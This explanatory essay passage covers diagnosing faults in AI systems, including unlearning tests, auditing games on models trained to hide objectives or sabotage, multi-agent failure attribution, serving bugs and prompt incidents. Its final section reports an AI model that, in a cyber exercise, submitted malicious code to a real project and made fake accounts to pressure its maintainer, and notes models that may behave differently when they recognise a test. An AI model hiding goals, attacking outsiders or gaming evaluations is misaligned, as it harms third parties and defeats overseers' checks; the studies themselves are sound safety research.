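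A poor result might still be due to the localization method, so Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, chose the location themselves. They picked a random 10% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward blocks and taught the model facts about fictitious authors by changing only what those neurons write to the residual stream. They then tried to make the model forget these facts by changing either the same neurons or a different random 10%.

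Knowing the right neurons made no detectable difference to unlearning. Lee and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on two models, using two measures of how well the model forgot the target facts and kept the rest. None of the 16 comparisons was close to statistical significance. Each was repeated only five times, which could hide a small advantage, but the average scores were also nearly the same.

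*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favorable conclusion by adding a harder test. The researchers trained models on the personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups, and confined each group's details to its own random 5% of the weights. They then scored unlearning methods on whether they changed the right weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller of the two models, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a method given the locations of the right weights scored 0.915.

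Judged by its answers, the model treated with the existing method had forgotten the email addresses almost as well. The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues retrained each model on other people's details and then asked for each forgotten address up to 200 times. The model repaired in the right weights leaked the fewest addresses. For phone numbers and driver's licenses, however, the two methods resisted this attack equally well. They also used different training objectives, so the choice of weights may not explain the whole difference in the email test.

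The two studies are compatible because Lee and colleagues tested the models right after unlearning, when a repair in the wrong place can look as good as one in the right place. Retraining can expose some repairs that only hid the information. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, a 2025 benchmark, similarly shows that existing unlearning methods barely alter the vectors that encode a concept, while ablating those vectors removes the knowledge.

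A fair repair test therefore needs at least a same-sized control repair in a random place, reworded prompts, tests of unrelated abilities and some retraining afterward. Even then, a correct diagnosis can fail the test if self-repair restores the behavior. Most of this evidence concerns isolated facts, and a disposition to give harmful advice may respond differently to repair.

### Predicting a new result

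A diagnosis should also predict something that the investigator didn't use to reach it. In the circuit, blaming A1 alone implies that $X$ is 6, which the engineer can check with one reading. In a network, blaming a feature might imply that ablating it will stop harmful answers on new prompts, or that amplifying it will produce them in a healthy model. The investigator should write down the prediction before running the experiment, because almost any result is easy to explain afterward.

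In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a large test of this kind from mistakes and oddities that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was given a function called with the numbers 10 and 2. In 26 of 30 answers, it gave the range of return values as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

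The researchers collected many such edits to prompts, some that changed a behavior by at least 50 percentage points and some that changed it by at most 15. They gave another language model the original conversation and asked it to predict whether an edit would matter. In some runs, it could also use one of three tools for reading the first model's activations:

- a sparse autoencoder, with a description of each feature;
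- an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations;
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words.

None of the tools improved the predictions, for either of the two main models studied or any of the three models making predictions. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but hardly ever connected them. For edits that changed the behavior, the natural-language autoencoder's output described a causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Ranking suspects by activity also doesn't show whether they caused the behavior.

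Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching and steering because a tool that can intervene could come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its outcome. The result is therefore not evidence against diagnosis by intervention. Whether a diagnosis based on patching would predict the effects of new prompts remains open.

### Planting a fault

Experimenters who plant a fault themselves can compare the diagnosis with a known answer. A model trained to have a particular problem is called a model organism. In an auditing game, one team trains such a model, and other teams try to find the problem without being told what it is.

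Anthropic researchers ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. According to Kocher and colleagues, the researchers trained a model to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The model's hidden objective was to please these reward models, and further training taught it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective.

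A human team can play a given game only once, because afterward it knows the answer. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an automated investigator that can play repeatedly. It solved the same game in 13% of attempts and tended to fix on an early hypothesis. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Success depended heavily on access to interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data. The 42% may be optimistic, since the researchers also used this game to develop the investigator.

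AuditBench extends the approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery or a hidden loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests. Half of the models learned their behavior from documents describing it and half from example conversations. All were then trained not to confess. An automated investigator questioned each model, submitted ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right.

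| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many simulated user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Many answers with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's outputs. Tools that read or change activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest models, which were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training against confession, these tools made the investigator slightly worse. The investigator sometimes had good evidence and failed to use it. For example, the sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems in a model that cheats on programming tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and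 code.

A method that flags every model as faulty would do well on a test with only faulty models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) therefore included two healthy models among five. A human working with an automated investigator identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the healthy models. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, which made the test easier.

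These games have a more basic limitation for fault diagnosis. They test whether an investigator can say what is wrong with a model, not which component is responsible. The organizers know that they planted flattery, but they don't know which heads or features produce it, because training could have used any of the trainable weights. In the control engineers' terms, the games mostly test detection and the identification of a fault's kind. LACUNA is unusual because the fault's location is known.

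### Faults in the training program

Software engineers also test "fault localization" for neural networks, but they usually mean finding faults in the program that trains the network. Typical faults are a wrong learning rate (the size of the steps by which training changes the weights), a wrong loss function or a missing layer. The tools return suggestions such as "change the activation function in layers 1 and 3". Unlike a faulty attention head, a bad learning rate affects every weight, and the remedy is to correct the program and train again.

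In *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024), Humbatova, Kim and colleagues compared four such tools on real faults from bug-reporting sites and on faults they injected into working programs. Three of the tools apply fixed rules to the program or to its behavior during training. The fourth, DeepFD, is a set of classifiers trained on programs with injected faults, and it can identify only five kinds of fault.

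| What counted as a correct answer | Best average recall | Best average precision |
|---|---|---|
| The one known fix | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Any fix that works at least as well | 0.61 | 0.41 |

(Recall is the share of the true faults that a tool reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are true.)

The researchers found the other fixes by changing the faulty program step by step, training each version ten times, and keeping those whose average accuracy roughly matched or exceeded that of the known fix. When these fixes also counted as correct, the best scores nearly doubled with the same tools. A benchmark that accepts only the planted fault can therefore mark a useful diagnosis wrong. The same would apply to heads and features wherever several repairs stop a behavior.

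In a follow-up, *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the faulty program and asked what was wrong. Its average recall was 0.91, far above that of any of the specialized tools. Some of the real faults came from public websites, so they may have been in GPT-4's training data. Still, a training program, unlike a list of weights, is ordinary source code that follows familiar conventions, so a language model can compare it with the many other programs in its training data.

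### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

How an experimenter plants a fault strongly affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and tuned them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also made 96 "students" by training clean models on the quirky models' answers.

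| How the model acquired its quirk | Average success of activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, as part of the model's original preference training | 10.8% |
| Learning from a model trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Learning from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Learning from a model trained on preferences | 5.6% |

(Preference training shows a model pairs of answers and teaches it to favor one of each pair.)

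The second row is probably closest to how a natural fault would arise, since the model learned the quirk along with everything else at that stage. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning data has an unnatural style that makes a quirk easier to spot, and that a student doesn't pick up this style from its teacher's answers. The ranking of training methods changed from quirk to quirk, so no single correction would make the scores realistic. These models have only about a billion parameters and their quirks are trivial, so the exact percentages may not apply to serious misbehavior in large models.

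Another reason for caution is that the tools Karvonen and colleagues tested had all helped in earlier auditing games but were no help with behaviors that nobody had planted. This suggests that success on planted behaviors may not carry over to natural ones. However, the task was also different, and predicting the effect of an edit may be harder than noticing a hidden habit. Emergent misalignment is an intermediate case, because Wang and colleagues chose the bad car advice used in training but didn't write the model's answer about robbing a bank.

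There is also a trade-off between making a fault realistic and knowing its location. Boglioni and colleagues know exactly where their facts are stored because they forced the facts into a random set of weights, which ordinary training would never do. When training can change any weight, the fault is more realistic but its location is unknown.

Classical diagnosis largely avoids this trade-off. A gate stuck at 1 gives the same outputs whether a manufacturing defect or an experimenter caused it, so an artificial fault can stand in for a natural one. Researchers can also check any proposed candidate against the system description, without knowing which gates the experimenter broke. This let Metodi and colleagues measure how far SAFARI's answers on the ISCAS-85 circuits were from the smallest possible. A shared set of models would make methods for networks easier to compare, but experimenters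 would need to plant the same misbehavior in many different ways. Otherwise a method could score well just by recognizing how they trained the models.

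## Does diagnosis work better on the system around the model?

Boglioni and colleagues knew where their fault was because they had inserted it. Engineers can sometimes be almost as sure where a natural fault is, if it lies in the software around the model. When someone sends a chatbot a question, a router picks a server, the server runs the model, and sampling code chooses each token. The model reads the question along with a system prompt containing the company's standing instructions. It may also read retrieved documents, tool results or messages from other models.

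The parts around the model have clear boundaries, and several have specifications. One sentence is enough to describe a router's job, whereas nobody has written down what attention head 7 in layer 12 should do. Engineers can also usually replace a part with last week's version. For these reasons, classical diagnosis often works much better here, but some of its assumptions still fail.

### Three bugs in one month

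In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had gotten worse. The complaints at first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic eventually traced them to three separate bugs, which it describes in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

| Faulty part | What went wrong | Models affected | Dates in 2025 |
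|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Short requests went to servers meant for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | From August 5, worse from August 29, first fix on September 4 |
| Server settings | Unsuitable tokens became probable, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 |
| Compiler for Google's chips | The code that picks out the most probable tokens sometimes returned the wrong ones | Haiku 3.5, Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | August 26 to September 12 |

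An engineer who assumes a single fault looks for what all the bad answers have in common. In late August, some bad Sonnet 4 answers came from the wrong servers and others from servers with the wrong settings. The only thing they certainly shared was Sonnet 4, so the engineer could blame the model when nothing was wrong with it. Some users made a similar inference and accused Anthropic of deliberately lowering the model's quality. Anthropic replied that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

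The routing bug affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour. Routing was also "sticky", meaning follow-up requests usually went to the same server, so one user could get a series of bad answers while another using the same model got none. The other two bugs caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports did not point to any single cause. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day a routine change sent more short requests to the wrong servers, but the engineers did not immediately connect the two.

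The compiler bug broke two of de Kleer and Williams's assumptions. It was intermittent, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. It also changed depending on whether debugging tools were on, so measuring the software disturbed it. In this respect, the serving software was harder to diagnose than a neural network, where reading an activation doesn't change the computation.

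In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a related problem in the sampling code, and the workaround also hid the compiler bug. In August 2025, its engineers corrected what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the bug. Similarly, an engineer who replaces only multiplier M2 in the circuit makes a correct repair, but the output at $G$ becomes wrong.

Anthropic's own tests missed much of the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), as late as September 12. It never managed to reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but went back to the earlier code there anyway. A company can repair a fault this way without finishing the diagnosis, as long as it has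 a working replacement for the suspect part.

### Taking lines out of a prompt

A system prompt is easier to take apart. On July 7, 2025, xAI updated some code upstream of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, and accidentally gave the chatbot old instructions. Grok began posting offensive replies and called itself "MechaHitler" in some of them. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI took the chatbot offline, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

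xAI then ran ablations on the instructions and blamed three lines, as it explained in a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes. One line told Grok to tell it like it is and not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The last told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

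Lines of a prompt make unusually good components because deleting one leaves an ordinary prompt, whereas ablating an attention head can put the model in an unnatural state. But lines, like heads, can be redundant, and then removing them one at a time would wrongly clear them. The line about tone is also harmless when the post is polite, so an investigator who tested it only on polite posts would find nothing. xAI gave no rates and did not explain whether any one line was enough to cause the misbehavior, so outsiders can't tell whether it found one cause with three parts or three separate causes.

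xAI also stated that the root cause was independent of the language model behind Grok. Removing lines can't establish this, because the model stayed the same throughout. None of the three lines asks for hatred, so the way the model responded to them must be part of the explanation. This is the AND case from earlier, with the prompt and the model as the two parts. Changing the prompt was much the quicker repair. Giving the same prompt to several other models would have shown how much of the blame belonged to this one.

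### Naming the agent and the step

Some systems divide a task among several agents, which are language models with their own instructions and tools. One might plan the work, another search the web, and a third write code. A log records every step, so an investigator can identify every component and read everything that passed between them.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, compiled a dataset called Who&When from 127 such systems, with 184 failures to explain. They define the culprit by an intervention. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected. The mistake is decisive if

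$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts as the cause.

This definition suits single faults. Suppose the web agent copies the wrong price at step 3, and the coding agent independently uses the wrong exchange rate at step 8. Correcting either mistake alone still leaves a wrong answer, so neither is decisive. Zhang, Yin and colleagues avoid this problem by also adjusting the steps after $t$ "to ensure correctness". Step 3 then counts as decisive, but only because they also repair step 8. The smallest repair corrects both steps, and the label can't record that because it holds only one agent and one step.

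Three experts labeled the failures by reading the logs, without testing any corrections, so their labels are judgments about what a correction would have done. The labeling took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, and each expert was at first unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

The researchers then had language models read the logs and identify the source of the failure. A model could read the whole log at once, go through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly decide which half contained the mistake. The last method resembles bisecting a chain of inverters but is much weaker, because the model has no measurement to show which half is faulty and must judge from the text.

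The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. On the dataset's one carefully hand-built system, no method found the right step more than 8.77% of the time, and some did worse than random guessing. The reasoning models tested, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, are old, so current models would probably score higher. Still, the results show that the cause can be hard to find even with a complete, readable record.

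Repeated runs provide evidence that a single log lacks. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) presents Famas, a method that reruns the failed task many times and ranks suspects with a suspiciousness formula like those used for lines of code. It did better on Who&When than all 12 methods it was compared with. A planner that acts in every run would look equally suspicious whether or not it was at fault, just like a neuron that is always active, so Famas considers which actions occurred as well as which agents were active.

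An investigator could also carry out the intervention in the definition, by correcting a step and rerunning the system from there. But one success would be weak evidence that the step caused the failure, because agents behave differently from run to run. Suppose the task succeeds in 40% of reruns from step 3 without the correction and 80% with it. The investigator would need about 23 reruns of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That many reruns is practical for one suspected step, but not for every step in a long log.

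### When the witnesses fail together

Diagnosis gets easier when several parts of a system perform the same task. For example, a car might have a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser-based distance sensor), each with its own neural network to detect obstacles ahead. The specification is that working detectors agree, so diagnosis doesn't require a description of how any of the networks works.

Suppose the radar reports an obstacle and the other two don't. The conflicts are {radar, camera} and {radar, lidar}, and the minimal candidates are {radar} and {camera, lidar}. If at most one detector can be faulty, it must be the radar. With only two detectors, a disagreement would show that there is a fault but not where it is. More generally, if every detector checks for the same thing, identifying any $k$ faulty ones from their disagreements takes at least $2k+1$ detectors, because the working ones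 must be a majority. An engineer can therefore calculate a perception system's diagnosability before anyone builds the car, and add a sensor where it is too low.

The calculation depends on how many detectors can fail at once. In thick fog, the camera and the lidar can both miss the truck while the radar detects it, and a majority vote would then wrongly identify the radar as faulty.

Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, studied the same problem in weather stations, where dust or debris can block rain gauges. A blocked gauge reads zero, which is also the most common correct reading, so the usual remedy is to compare it with its neighbors. Four existing methods found isolated faults well but struggled when an event such as a dust storm had blocked a large cluster, because the blocked gauges' readings then matched. Tematelewo combined statistical fault detection with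 consistency-based diagnosis, so that the diagnosis had to fit all the network's readings together. Two of the resulting methods detected clustered faults better than the existing ones.

Systems with several agents can have the same problem. Every agent in Who&When's automatically generated systems ran on GPT-4o. Agents that share a model probably share many of its mistakes, so one agent's approval of another's work may be little evidence that the work is correct, just as two blocked gauges can agree on a wrong reading.

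A neural network can also supply the system description when nobody has written one. Ozgunay, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues (2026) do this for industrial plants in *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis*. They use normal data to learn a graph of which sensors influence which others, and this graph serves as the system description. A network trained on the same data predicts each sensor's next reading, and sensors that repeatedly deviate from the prediction count as symptoms.

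This method treats the influences between sensors as the components that can be faulty, because a leaking pipe can make several healthy sensors give strange readings. It traces paths through the graph to the symptoms and then computes minimal diagnoses as hitting sets, as Reiter did. To rank the diagnoses, Ozgunay and colleagues fine-tune the network on data from the faulty period and check which influences it weights differently, which is a form of model diffing. They report that this ranks the faulty components near the top.

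The method assumes that the sensors work and that the fault is strong and persistent. It also relies on the learned graph, so an influence missing from the graph could hide a real fault. The network here is only a tool for diagnosing the plant. When the component that may be at fault is itself a network, such as the one behind the car's camera, comparing detectors can show that it missed the truck but not why.

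### Replaying an incident

Investigators ran into the same limit after an incident at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. The institute had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project unconnected with the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer.

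Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that case with simulated tools. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers edited the summary from just before the malicious submission and let the model continue. Starting from that summary holds the rest of the history fixed, but it can't test whether something earlier led the model to make that submission.

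The summary was an obvious possible cause because it misleadingly described real people as simulated, with words such as "persona". The researchers replaced this wording in every replay, then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise or that the model was on the real internet. They ran 25 replays for each number of clarifications tested. Mythos 5 continued the attack or prepared a further one in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications.

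The researchers added clarifying facts about the maintainer cumulatively, so the replays don't measure the effect of each one. But all 16 together made no difference, so there is little reason to test them separately. Some could cancel others, but that is unlikely because they all point the same way. Adding one more section that explicitly told the model not to attack reduced the number of replays in which it continued from 25 to 3.

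The replays also show that a model's answers about a situation are a poor measure of what it will do. When asked directly after more than about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked just as often when it resumed the task.

In a separate test, the researchers replaced the model and kept the system around it the same, which is the closest anyone can come to replacing an adder in a circuit. Across 100 simulated hacking exercises, they counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target.

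| Company | Model | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Since the exercises were the same, the differences must come from the models. However, a language model, unlike an adder, may behave differently under test than in use. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. GPT-6 Astra usually concluded that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer Anthropic models are better behaved or just better at recognizing a test.

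Cutting off internet access would have stopped the real attack whatever the model was like, and the institute no longer enables it by default in such tests. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute argues that test environments must prevent harm regardless of how models behave. Removing internet access requires no diagnosis of the model, but a company can't do it if its customers want an agent that uses the internet. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching whatever conclusions let it finish its task, but they call their evidence indirect because they lack details of the training. Someone with access to the weights would have to go back to examining attention heads and features to find what in the network produces the behavior.
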